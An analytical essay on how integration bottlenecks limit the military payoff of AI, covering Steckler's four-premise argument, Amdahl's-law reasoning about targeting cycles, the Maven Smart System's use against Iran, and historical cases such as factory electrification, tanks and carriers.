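# Integration bottlenecks and the military payoff of advanced AI

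## The claim and the terms it uses

Armed forces use AI to sift surveillance images, pick out possible targets, plan supply and steer drones over the last stretch of an attack. Before such a system helps a force fight better, someone has to supply it with usable data, test it, buy enough of it, train people to use it and revise units' combat procedures. An integration bottleneck is any of these steps that limits how quickly or how much AI improves a force's ability to fight. Analysts disagree about how severe the bottlenecks are and whether a government can ease them by decree. The answers affect how quickly a lead in AI could become a military advantage.

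The American government has bet that it can. In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, committed to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that speed would win it. He set a six-month deadline for users to give senior officials a first demonstration of seven flagship projects, and required the newest commercial models to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release.

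In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that August, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) judged American military AI "still far from reaching its transformative potential". He found that most of the AI in service was narrow software that helps people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. He granted that AI had made American air strikes on Iran much faster and more numerous, but thought it had neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights.

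### The argument in four premises

Steckler does not present his case as a formal argument, and other sceptics stress different parts of it. The reasoning can be put in order as follows.

1. Military advantage comes from using a technology well, not from possessing it.
2. Using AI well requires complements, meaning things the technology needs beside it, such as data, trained people or a new organisation.
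3. Complements change more slowly than AI does.
4. More capable AI will not quickly supply the complements itself.

Therefore the military payoff of advanced AI (today's frontier systems and anything beyond them) will be late or limited.

Premise 1 depends on the difference between invention, which is making a working technology for the first time, and diffusion, which is its spread into regular use across an organisation or an economy. The standard example is the aircraft carrier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft for their time, but the Americans gained a decisive advantage from how they organised and operated theirs. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, wrote in a memorandum that "the revolution itself takes place only when new concepts of operation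 develop". Steckler builds on the scholars Michael Horowitz, who ties the speed of adoption to money and organisational change, and Jeffrey Ding, who holds that diffusion matters more than invention. Nuclear weapons fit the premise less well, since even a small arsenal can deter without much skill in using it. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has compared AI to nuclear weapons, and anyone who takes that comparison literally has a reason to doubt premise 1.

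Nobody in this dispute seems to reject premise 2. Hegseth himself wrote that an AI-first force "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows", and much of his memorandum consists of orders to build complements. The services had 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data. Each service chief and combatant commander had to name someone to develop AI and fighting methods in tandem. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" gained the power to waive any requirement that Congress had not written into law. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has conceded that the department historically under-deployed AI.

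The disagreement starts at premise 3. Steckler illustrates it with the Army's fitness test. The Army began to redesign the test in 2013, declared a version official in 2022, then reopened it, and settled the test only in June 2025. Congress also intervened. He reasons that if a fitness test takes twelve years, changing how the military fights will be harder still. The example is weak, because nobody's survival depended on a quicker answer.

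Some complements arrive quickly. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that his team sat in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and built an AI agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. This is a developer's own figure for a single task, but the people who knew the job and the people who knew the tool worked together from the start, and no long reform had to come first. According to ExecutiveGov's *Emil Michael’s 6 Critical Tech Areas* (2026), an article that also advertises an industry summit, the department's number of AI users grew nearly twentyfold in a year. A count of users is a poor guide to combat value, but it shows that access can spread quickly.

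Other complements have lagged behind the orders. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had filled three of ten posts in its Responsible AI Division by February 2026 and that 29 of 64 planned responsible AI efforts remained incomplete in April (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Officials cited a restructuring and other priorities, so the delays may be due as much to choice as to the inherent slowness of the work. New organisations also take time to set up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders were still setting deadlines to firm up the command two months after Hegseth proposed it.

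In late 2026, Michael said that the military was still quite conservative about using AI to fight and "not that sophisticated" with AI-generated targets, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. This seems at odds with Steckler's account of the targeting software used against Iran. Michael also had a motive to play down the military's use of AI, because an AI targeting system had played a part in planning an American strike on an Iranian girls' school. He declined to discuss the strike.

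Steckler himself limits premise 3. He expects a total war with a peer such as China to remove most political and bureaucratic obstacles, though parts shortages and some technical problems would persist. The premise is therefore strongest in peacetime or a limited war.

Premise 4 matters mainly for the AI that may follow today's software. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) uses the looser phrase "human-level intelligence". Superhuman AI clearly outperforms the best people at most intellectual work. If such a system could clean the data, write the training courses, plan the trials and redesign the supply chain, then decades of slow reform by human staffs would be weak evidence about how long integration will take. Steckler's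 evidence bears on the first three premises, and he says little about this possibility beyond remarking that AI could speed up any step in approving a mission.

American documents from late 2026 use a confusingly similar term. An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which includes the existing legal definition of AI, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains. In response, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. No technical milestone prompted the change, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

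Someone who expects AGI within a few years can also accept all four premises, because they concern what happens after the technology exists. So the argument does not depend on the view of the people Webster calls skeptics, who think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all.

### Delay, ceiling and a shrinking lead

"Late or limited" is an imprecise conclusion, and people who argue about it often conflate three claims. The first is that the payoff is delayed. The second is that the payoff has a ceiling, so that more time or better AI eventually stops helping. The third is that a leader's edge over its rival shrinks. The four premises support the first claim. The second needs a further premise, such as that some complement never arrives, and the third needs a premise about the rival.

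Steckler's paper happens to contain an example of each, though only one of them is really about AI.

THAAD, a missile defence system, is an example of delay. The Pentagon awarded the contract in 1992 and testing began in 1995, but years of failures followed and the first system reached the field only in 2008. Steckler now counts THAAD as critical to protecting American and partner forces in the Middle East. The sixteen-year wait did not limit its eventual usefulness, and we can't tell from the wait alone whether any rival caught up.

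The Maven Smart System, AI-supported software built by Palantir that the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets, is an example of a possible ceiling. In the war with Iran, commanders had its speed when they wanted it, yet Steckler judges that the bombing struggled to produce favourable strategic or operational outcomes. A benefit can be limited even when it arrives on time, and a limit on what faster targeting can achieve does not give the other side the same software. One campaign, judged within months, cannot establish a permanent ceiling, but it does show that striking more targets is not the same as getting a better result.

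The clearest example of a shrinking edge is the Shahed, Iran's cheap attack drone. The American firm SpektreWorks reverse-engineered it, won a contract in summer 2025 and had its own version, LUCAS, flying in combat less than a year later. The Shahed had already proved useful to Iran and did not become less so, but Iran's lead shrank because an adversary quickly copied the design. A lead can therefore erode through fast diffusion rather than slow integration. Where a technology's complements are hard to build, a rival who copies the technology still lacks them.

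A little arithmetic makes the relation between delay and lead exact. Suppose that a leader obtains a system *g* years before its rival, and that the two need *L* and *R* years respectively to integrate it. The leader then has the working capability to itself for

*g* + *R* − *L* years.

If both need five years, the delays cancel and the lead is still *g*. Michael puts China six months to a year behind the United States in AI. If the gap is a year, and the United States needs five years to integrate a system while China needs four, the United States has no military lead. This calculation treats AI as a single system that arrives once, but new models keep arriving, and a military that has integrated one may integrate the next more easily. Even so, the calculation shows that the difference between *L* and *R* is what matters. Steckler's evidence is mostly about *L*. He says little about *R*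 beyond warning that China has invested in the mechanisms of diffusion that the United States and its allies struggle with most.

This bears on the largest claim in the debate, that AGI would give one state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals with acceptable losses. Webster attributes a version of this claim to the camp he calls sprinters, who expect the first country to reach AGI to gain enduring advantages. A low enough ceiling on the military payoff would refute their view, as would a rival that integrates AI fast enough to close the gap, but delay alone does not.

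### Decision support and physical control

How much the premises prove also depends on what the AI does. Some military AI supports decisions by ranking targets, summarising intelligence or drafting plans, and a person acts on the output. Other AI controls a physical machine, such as a drone that finds its own way without satellite navigation.

Decision support is simpler to build and spread, because a software update doesn't require a factory. It is also cheaper to test, although a realistic test of something as complicated as war is still hard to design. Its typical problems are scattered or unlabelled data, false statements from language models, scarce computing power and commanders who do not trust it.

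AI that controls a machine has most of these problems and physical ones too. A drone must carry its own processor, sensors and battery. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models available on such small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and that each added sensor adds weight and uses power. Someone must also manufacture the drones in quantity, find motors and batteries that do not come from China, and keep the drones clear of friendly aircraft and artillery. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably close for big aircraft like Anduril's YFQ-44A, an unmanned companion to fighter jets, but that small expendable drones still need significant breakthroughs in models and batteries. He writes that every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot.

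Evidence about one kind is therefore a poor guide to the other. Hetrick's 85 hours saved at Fort Campbell are no reason to expect autonomous swarms soon, and the difficulty of building swarms is a weak reason to doubt the value of software for staff officers.

### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping categories. Technical problems are the research and engineering still needed to make a system feasible at scale. Cultural inertia is resistance to change among people in the Pentagon and the services, and bureaucratic processes are the policies and procedures those people must follow to buy or change anything. Political obstacles come from elected officials, companies, interest groups and voters. Industrial challenges concern factories, labour and funding. Testing and evaluation requirements are the trials for safety, performance and reliability that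 precede wide use. Integration complexities arise in the units that must learn to use and trust new equipment. Oversight constraints are the delays that remain because people must approve or supervise what a system does. Integration bottlenecks can occur in any of the eight categories, whereas "integration complexities" covers only the work inside units.

Some of these barriers are deliberate. Steckler argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight rather than abolish them, because soldiers will not use equipment they do not trust and unready equipment gets people killed. Removing barriers of this kind could lower the military payoff.

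He built the list from a case study of autonomous drones, from interviews with people in the Defense Department, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities, and from his own service as an Army aviation officer. That service gives him inside knowledge and perhaps a grievance. He thinks the Army wasted a decade on pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, and in 2021 it named his squadron its top aviation battalion partly for persisting with that pairing. He does not say how many people he interviewed or how he chose them, and his endnotes cite only a handful, some of them unnamed. He also calls autonomous drones one of the hardest challenges in military AI, so generalising from them will tend to overestimate the delay elsewhere. He sorts the barriers by kind but does not measure how long a delay each one causes. He focuses on the American military, and the foreign force he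 compares with it most closely, Ukraine's, is fighting for national survival.

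## Why speeding up one step may not speed up the whole

Steckler sorts barriers by kind, but this doesn't show which barrier is holding a force back at a given moment or how much the force would gain by removing it. The calculation needed to work that out depends on whether the question is how long a single strike takes or how many strikes a force can carry out in a day.

### Elapsed time and volume

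Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study of how an American army corps took up AI, describes a strike as a chain of steps. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units, and fire. Suppose that one step takes a share *p* of the total time and that AI makes it *s* times faster. The other steps still take 1 − *p* of the old total, and the accelerated step now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to predict the benefit of a faster component:

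overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In an invented example, finding the target takes 30 minutes of a 50-minute cycle, and AI makes that step 50 times faster. Finding the target now takes 36 seconds, but the other steps still take 20 minutes, so the whole cycle takes 20.6 minutes and is about 2.4 times faster. Even if finding the target took no time, the cycle would be only 2.5 times faster. For elapsed time, the bottleneck is therefore whichever step takes longest in the shortened cycle.

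Volume works differently, because a force can work on many targets at once. Its daily output equals the rate of its slowest stage. If analysts can find 1,000 targets a day, commanders can approve 400 and aircraft can hit 300, the force strikes 300. If analysts could find 5,000, the force would still strike 300. Sending enough aircraft to hit 500 would raise output to 400, where approval becomes the bottleneck.

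A change can therefore improve the number of strikes per day or the time each one takes without affecting the other. Extra aircraft raise the daily total but don't shorten any strike, while faster target finding can shorten every strike without adding to the total. Shorter strikes may still matter a great deal, because a missile launcher that drives away after half an hour escapes the 50-minute cycle but is still in place when the 21-minute one ends.

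### Maven from 2017 to the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is the best public test of these rules because the Pentagon set out to speed up target finding and then used the system in a large air campaign.

Project Maven began in April 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a history of the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. By the end of 2017 the team had given object-detection software to special operators in Somalia, who found it useless and disconnected it. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the labels flickered on and off because the software processed each frame of video separately. The team then sent someone who understood the screeners' work to sit among them and help tune the software. During a live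 raid the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the screeners had seen, though more than half of its detections were still wrong.

Maven went from training to live use in under a year, which Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, cites as a sign that AI reaches combat much sooner than older technologies did. That is true of the first use, but useful performance took longer. According to Manson, the software was "extremely shonky" for years afterwards.

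Google, an early supplier, declined to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project, asked Palantir for a single screen where users could see all the data and act on it, and this became the Maven Smart System. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not handle snow or tanks, so the Americans gathered new imagery and pressed their suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight, according to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026). The corps was soon passing Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. By 2026 every American combatant command had the system and NATO had bought its own.

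CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, quotes Cukor's recollection that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If those figures are taken literally, Amdahl's law implies that automating the gathering could make an analyst up to 33 times faster. Cukor was probably speaking loosely, and even a 33-fold gain for analysts would not shorten the time an aircraft takes to reach its target.

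### Targets processed and targets struck

The most quoted figures for Maven's performance come from an unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced its computer-vision models. According to Steckler, the official said the military went from processing fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and to 5,000 once Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, gives the last two figures as the number of targets the system could process. CSIS says the same official claimed a tenfold and then a fivefold gain in targeting speed. The ratios agree, but speed and daily capacity are different quantities, and neither Steckler nor CSIS defines "processing". According to Manson, the language models speed up the work that lets people decide quickly, but they do not find the targets.

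For strikes there is an official count. US Central Command, or CENTCOM, which ran the campaign against Iran, reported about 6,000 targets struck in the first 13 days in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Later editions gave more than 11,000 after 29 days and more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day. The first 24 hours alone accounted for about 1,000. Subtracting each total from the next gives the pace of the campaign:

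| Days of the campaign | Targets struck by the end | Average per day in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–13 | 6,000 | about 420 |
| 14–29 | 11,000 | about 310 |
| 30–38 | 13,000 | about 220 |

Over the whole campaign, forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day, or 7 percent of the 5,000 that Maven could supposedly process. The gap might reflect careful selection, not necessarily wasted processing, because processing a target can end in rejecting it. Probasco reports that the Army's goal for the system is 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets.

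The strike count does not show how much AI contributed, either. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no daily count from an earlier campaign for comparison. Staffs also prepare target lists before a war starts. Manson told Hendrix that the 1,000 strikes were not necessarily because of AI, although CENTCOM credits AI with cutting some steps from days or hours to as little as seconds.

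The decline in the table is more informative. The daily rate fell by more than three quarters between the first day and the last nine days, and there is no sign that Maven got slower, so something else must have limited the rate.

### What limited the rest

A general shortage of ammunition is unlikely to explain the fall in the strike rate. The United States did use many of its long-range missiles. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that it fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, which may have been nearly all of those available in the region, because ships have to return to port to reload. CSIS's later *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that the United States used about a third of its pre-war stock of Tomahawks and of the air-launched JASSM missile, and about half of its newer Precision Strike Missiles. But once American aircraft had destroyed much of Iran's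 air defence, they could fly closer and drop guided bombs, which were plentiful. Each bomb costs under $100,000, compared with $2.6 million for a JASSM with the same 1,000-pound payload. The strike rate kept falling after the switch to these bombs.

The evidence on whether aircraft were the bottleneck is thinner. Hegseth boasted at a victory press conference that the campaign had used "less than 10 percent" of American combat power (Washington Free Beacon), but aircraft parked in the United States could not hit targets in Iran without nearby bases and tankers. CENTCOM counted more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, roughly one for each target struck. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) gave 10,200 sorties for all 38 days, so either the two offices count different things or one of them is wrong. Flights and strikes would rise together if aircraft were the bottleneck,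 but also if planners ordered as many flights as they had targets.

The time commanders took to approve strikes is not public. GZERO Media says AI's gains came in the steps before a strike is authorised, which is consistent with approval now taking up a larger share of the cycle. If so, the strike on the girls' school at Minab suggests that some of that time was not wasted.

The Americans may also have been running out of targets worth hitting. On 11 March, the twelfth day, President Trump told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left to target". CENTCOM's forces struck about 7,000 more targets after that week. Either Trump was wrong or many of the later targets mattered less. The White House's breakdown by type covers only about 7,500 of the 13,000 targets, so it is hard to tell which.

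The decline seems most likely to have come from a shrinking supply of worthwhile targets and a deliberate choice of pace, though the public record doesn't show how much each contributed. Faster processing would not help with either, but better detection might if targets were scarce because Iran had hidden them rather than because they had been destroyed.

The answer would probably be different in a war with China. CSIS judges that American missile stocks were already insufficient for such a war before the Iran campaign. It would also be harder for aircraft to get close enough to drop cheap bombs. Ammunition supply could then become the slowest stage, in which case finding targets faster would mainly make a force run out of ammunition sooner.

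### Whether the strikes brought strategic results

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the campaign against Iran three objectives: to destroy the country's missile and drone capabilities, its navy, and the arms industry that could rebuild them. In April he said American forces had achieved all three. The White House claimed that those forces had destroyed 150 warships and more than 85 percent of Iran's defence industrial base, and that Iran had agreed to a ceasefire and to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

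Outside analysts support part of this. By CSIS's count, Iran launched over 500 ballistic missiles and over 2,000 drones in the first four days of the war. After a week, its missile launches had fallen by 90 percent and its drone launches by 83 percent. Heinrichs (2026), in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*, also stresses the early drop. The drop is the best evidence that speed had some value, because it coincided with the heaviest bombing, and a launcher destroyed on the first day cannot fire on the second. But Iran may also have fired less to conserve its missiles.

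Steckler compares the strike totals with the count of attack sorties over Vietnam, which ran to hundreds of thousands and was a notoriously bad measure of success. Manson made a related point to Bateman, that a government can hit targets faster and still not know whether it has misjudged the enemy's will to fight. By November 2026 Trump was calling the war "effectively over", yet The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* reported that attacks on ships in the strait had reached a record in October and that there was little sign of a deal. In April the White House had said that 97 percent of Iran's naval mines were gone. In November Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that at least 12 vessels had hit mines in a single week, though a British monitoring service attributed damage to a number of ships to unidentified projectiles. The same article credits the American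 military with restoring Gulf oil shipments to pre-war levels.

Caine's three objectives are all about destroying things, and the administration can reasonably claim success on them if its own damage figures are roughly right. The critics want a settlement, which depends on decisions in Tehran that targeting software can't speed up. Their criticism applies more to bombing as a way to reach a settlement than to AI, since a campaign planned by hand would have faced the same problem.

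### Moving on to the next bottleneck

Striking the same number of targets with far fewer people is still a real gain, and it may be a very large one. Probasco found that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, widely considered the most efficient in American history. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell used more than 2,000.

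The comparison is rough because it rests on exercises, Probasco publishes no scores for either cell, and the 20 people exclude the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped develop the system. But no one has published a better one, and in 2026 CSIS still called it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. By 2024 the corps could pass a target digitally in under a minute, according to the officer quoted by C4ISRNET. In December 2025 it was sharing targeting data through Maven while testing drones and counter-drone equipment, the Department of War reported.

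Commanders can assign freed-up staff to other work, and they have a reason to, because under Amdahl's law removing one bottleneck raises the return on removing the next. Before AI arrived, halving the 20 minutes spent on other steps would have cut the illustrative cycle from 50 minutes to 40, making it 1.25 times as fast. After AI has shortened target finding, the same reform cuts the total from 20.6 minutes to 10.6, making the cycle almost twice as fast.

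Maven's developers accordingly expanded the system beyond its first task, detecting objects in video. They built the shared screen because detections were of little use to people who could not act on them, then added a tool that ranks the aircraft or weapons available for each strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says staff now do in one system what used to require moving detections by hand between eight or nine. Palantir has since added software to help with the slow process of clearing intelligence for release to allies. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later CENTCOM, encouraged such changes by judging the project on how efficiently it handled targets instead of on development milestones, which left the team free to change direction.

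This reply to the sceptics is strong where the next bottleneck is also software or staff, but weaker where it is a factory. Lockheed Martin plans to raise its capacity for THAAD interceptors from 96 a year to 400, and RTX intends to make more than 1,000 Tomahawks a year, so money is going towards the factory bottleneck. But CSIS estimates that munitions take two to four years to arrive after the Pentagon signs a contract. By contrast, the corps and its suppliers completed a full cycle of developing, testing and revising Maven every 90 days.

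## How long earlier technologies took to change warfare

Updating Maven takes far less time than replacing missiles, but earlier technologies differed even more in how long they took to change warfare. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test. It first used laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968, but more than thirty years passed before most of the bombs it dropped in a war were guided. Sceptics about military AI rely on the slow cases, so it matters why those were slow and whether AI resembles them.

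### Two theories of diffusion

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in his adoption-capacity theory that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) assesses the financial burden by the price of the hardware and by whether the underlying technology is commercial or exclusively military. The organisational burden is heavy when an innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main task, or lowers the standing of an influential group such as an air force's fighter pilots.

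An innovation can require a lot of money but little reorganisation, or the reverse. According to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, nuclear weapons were very expensive but required little reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs little, yet older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never took it up, because it would have meant changing how they worked. Carrier warfare required both money and reorganisation. A rival can also blunt an innovation without adopting it, and most countries have preferred to threaten American carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

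In a book summarised by Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, argues that nations rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries than by dominating a few leading ones. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and delivers its full benefits only when related technologies change too. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, extend the idea to armed forces. They expect such a technology to affect many military tasks and raise the output of arms factories, with most of these effects coming late. They also expect it to favour militaries that can draw on a broad civilian base of engineers and suppliers.

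Britain and Russia around the First World War offer a test of whether a military needs a broad civilian industry to benefit from electricity. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and built advanced electric mines, but the civilian economy had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical company. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans learned its marching orders from poorly protected radio messages and took 100,000 prisoners. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists. This makes general backwardness a less likely explanation for Russia's lag in military electrification, although two countries and two technologies are a small sample.

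The two theories lead to different expectations about rivals. Horowitz, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, expects moving first to bring a limited advantage in most applications because AI is a general-purpose technology. In 2018 he wrote that AI driven by commercial firms could narrow the gap between the United States and China, though he also described conditions under which it would not. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology is a poor measure of adopting it, and that a country with a thin industrial base may take decades longer to use it well. These views can both be right, because a rival may obtain a comparable AI model within months, which makes the leader's head start (*g* in the earlier calculation) small, and still need many years to integrate it, which makes *R* large.

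### Why factories took forty years to electrify

American factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. In 1899 motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in manufacturing. They had overtaken steam by 1920 and supplied about 78 percent in 1929, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts along each ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to machines in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft and belt turned all day, even when few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop a room or an entire plant. Early buyers of electric motors usually replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts.

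The larger gains came when firms gave each group of machines, and eventually each machine, its own motor. They could then switch off idle machines and arrange the rest in the order of the work. But to do this, a firm had to redesign its factory, and often build a new one, while the old one still ran. David and Wright, in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, found that for about three decades American manufacturing output grew by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labour and capital it used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year on the same measure.

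Some of the delay in switching to electricity was sensible. Devine notes that in the early 1890s a large plant could usually run its machines more cheaply on steam, and that young power companies often couldn't supply enough current. An integration bottleneck accounts only for the delay that remains once a technology is good enough and cheap enough to be worth having, so it doesn't explain why an owner waited for cheaper electricity.

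Ding and Dafoe apply electricity's timetable to AI. Counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, they suggest that AI's main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. This assumes that AI follows the same course as electricity, and they warn that the two differ in important ways. Their dates also show that single applications can take less time. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 and had fully integrated it 15 years later. Submarines, their example of faster adoption, took about 13 years to go from the first modern boat in 1900 to substantial fleets in all the leading navies, only slightly less time than radio. Electricity took decades to spread through everything an armed force did, and British radio intelligence was already helping to defeat German submarines before American industry had finished electrifying.

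### Tanks, carriers and guided bombs

Tanks first fought in September 1916, about nineteen months after Britain set up a committee to develop them. In May 1940 Germany attacked in the west with roughly 2,400 tanks. France alone had more than 3,000, many with thicker armour and bigger guns. But most German tanks, unlike most French ones, carried radios, so German commanders could redirect moving units much more easily. French doctrine prescribed a tightly controlled battle that advanced in stages, and the army assigned much of its armour to support the infantry. Germany concentrated its tanks in ten divisions with their own motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. CSET describes this separation of tank units from soldiers on foot as the organisational change that accompanied the new way of fighting. German tanks reached the Channel ten days after the attack began.

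The German victory also owed much to luck, and to a French decision to send the best mobile forces into the Low Countries while the main attack came through the Ardennes. The 1940 campaign therefore doesn't isolate the effect of doctrine, but it still counts against the view that the inventor keeps the advantage. The Treaty of Versailles had barred Germany from owning tanks, and it formed its first panzer divisions only in 1935. Britain and France had a head start of almost twenty years, which Germany overcame in five. Starting late may even have helped. Horowitz argues that it helped the German navy before 1914, because when the dreadnought made older battleships obsolete, Germany had no large old fleet to rebuild or abandon.

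The aircraft carrier took about as long to change warfare. The Royal Navy flew fighters from HMS *Furious* in 1917 and completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. Britain led the world in battleship warfare, and Horowitz writes that its navy at first wanted carriers to provide spotter aircraft for its battleships. American and Japanese officers developed the carrier into a mobile airfield. Six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and American carrier aircraft sank four of those six at Midway the following June.

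The 25 years from *Furious* to Midway overstate the organisational delay, because navies were partly waiting for better aircraft. The frail aeroplanes of 1917 could not have replaced a battleship's guns under any doctrine. American codebreakers and shipyards also deserve some of the credit for the advantage over Japan, which CSET attributes to American organisation.

The slow spread of laser-guided bombs is harder to explain by the technology arriving too early. American aircraft dropped thousands of them over Vietnam, and in 1972 used them to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge, which had survived hundreds of earlier sorties. Yet guided weapons made up only about 8 percent of the munitions American aircraft dropped in the 1991 Gulf War, compared with about two thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kreps attributes the slow spread of early laser-guided bombs to long testing, disputes between the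 services and slow changes in doctrine.

Laser-guided bombs needed someone to keep a laser on the target, but many aircraft had no equipment to aim one, and cloud, smoke or dust could block the beam. Much of the increase in the use of guided bombs after 1991 came from a cheap kit that steers an ordinary bomb by satellite and works through cloud. The kit removed the need for a laser, a complement that the earlier bombs depended on. This is a small counterexample to premise 4, the claim that more capable AI will not quickly supply its own complements.

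The percentages also understate what guided bombs had achieved by 1991. Most of the bombs dropped in the Gulf War were unguided, but CSET calls the performance of precision weapons and their supporting sensors decisive. A technology can change a campaign well before a force uses it for most tasks.

### Three fast cases

The three weeks between the first atomic test and the bombing of Hiroshima understate how long it took to bring the bomb into use. The Manhattan Project began in 1942, the Army Air Forces started modifying B-29 bombers to carry the weapon in 1943, and a dedicated unit had trained since late 1944. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima also had a different design from the one tested in New Mexico. The interval was short because the Americans prepared the aircraft and crews while the scientists were still building the bomb. The bomb also suited a bombing campaign that was already under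 way, and a single one did so much damage that nobody had to work out how to use it skilfully.

American industry switched to war production at a similar pace. It built roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 90,000 in 1944. Ding and Dafoe put the wartime total at over 250,000, more than Britain and Germany produced together. In a 2023 commentary, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimates that Allied factories at the height of the war were making over 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as Axis factories.

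This fast change depended on the slow one before it. By 1940 American plants had electric machinery, plentiful power and managers who understood mass production. Russia's need was also urgent in the First World War, but it lacked this industrial base. When the fighting cut off imports of electrical equipment, its factories could not make replacements, even with the support of a war industry committee. The United States also had some warning, since British and French orders were expanding its aircraft plants well before Pearl Harbor. Steckler fears that a war with China would not give American forces similar time to rework their doctrine, training and supply.

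Small attack drones spread quickly in Ukraine because most of the parts were already on sale. The typical model is a first-person-view drone, which is derived from hobbyists' racing drones and steered through video goggles. Neither army had many when Russia invaded in February 2022. Steckler reports that Ukraine and Russia now each make millions of unmanned systems a year, mostly first-person-view drones. When jamming began to cut the radio link, units flew drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable instead.

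Both armies adopted these drones so quickly that neither got a decisive advantage from them. Horowitz's older example is the machine gun, which helped the attacker when only one side had it but, once both sides had it along with barbed wire, helped produce the stalemate of the First World War.

### What separates fast from slow

A technology can change warfare sooner if it fits equipment that a force already has, as the atomic bomb did, but that is not always enough. Laser-guided bombs also fitted aircraft in service, and a radio fitted any warship. According to Ding and Dafoe, the US Navy was slow with radio because senior officers saw it as a direct threat to their authority on board. Captains had been free to decide for themselves when headquarters could not reach them, and radio could shift that control to headquarters without any change to the ship.

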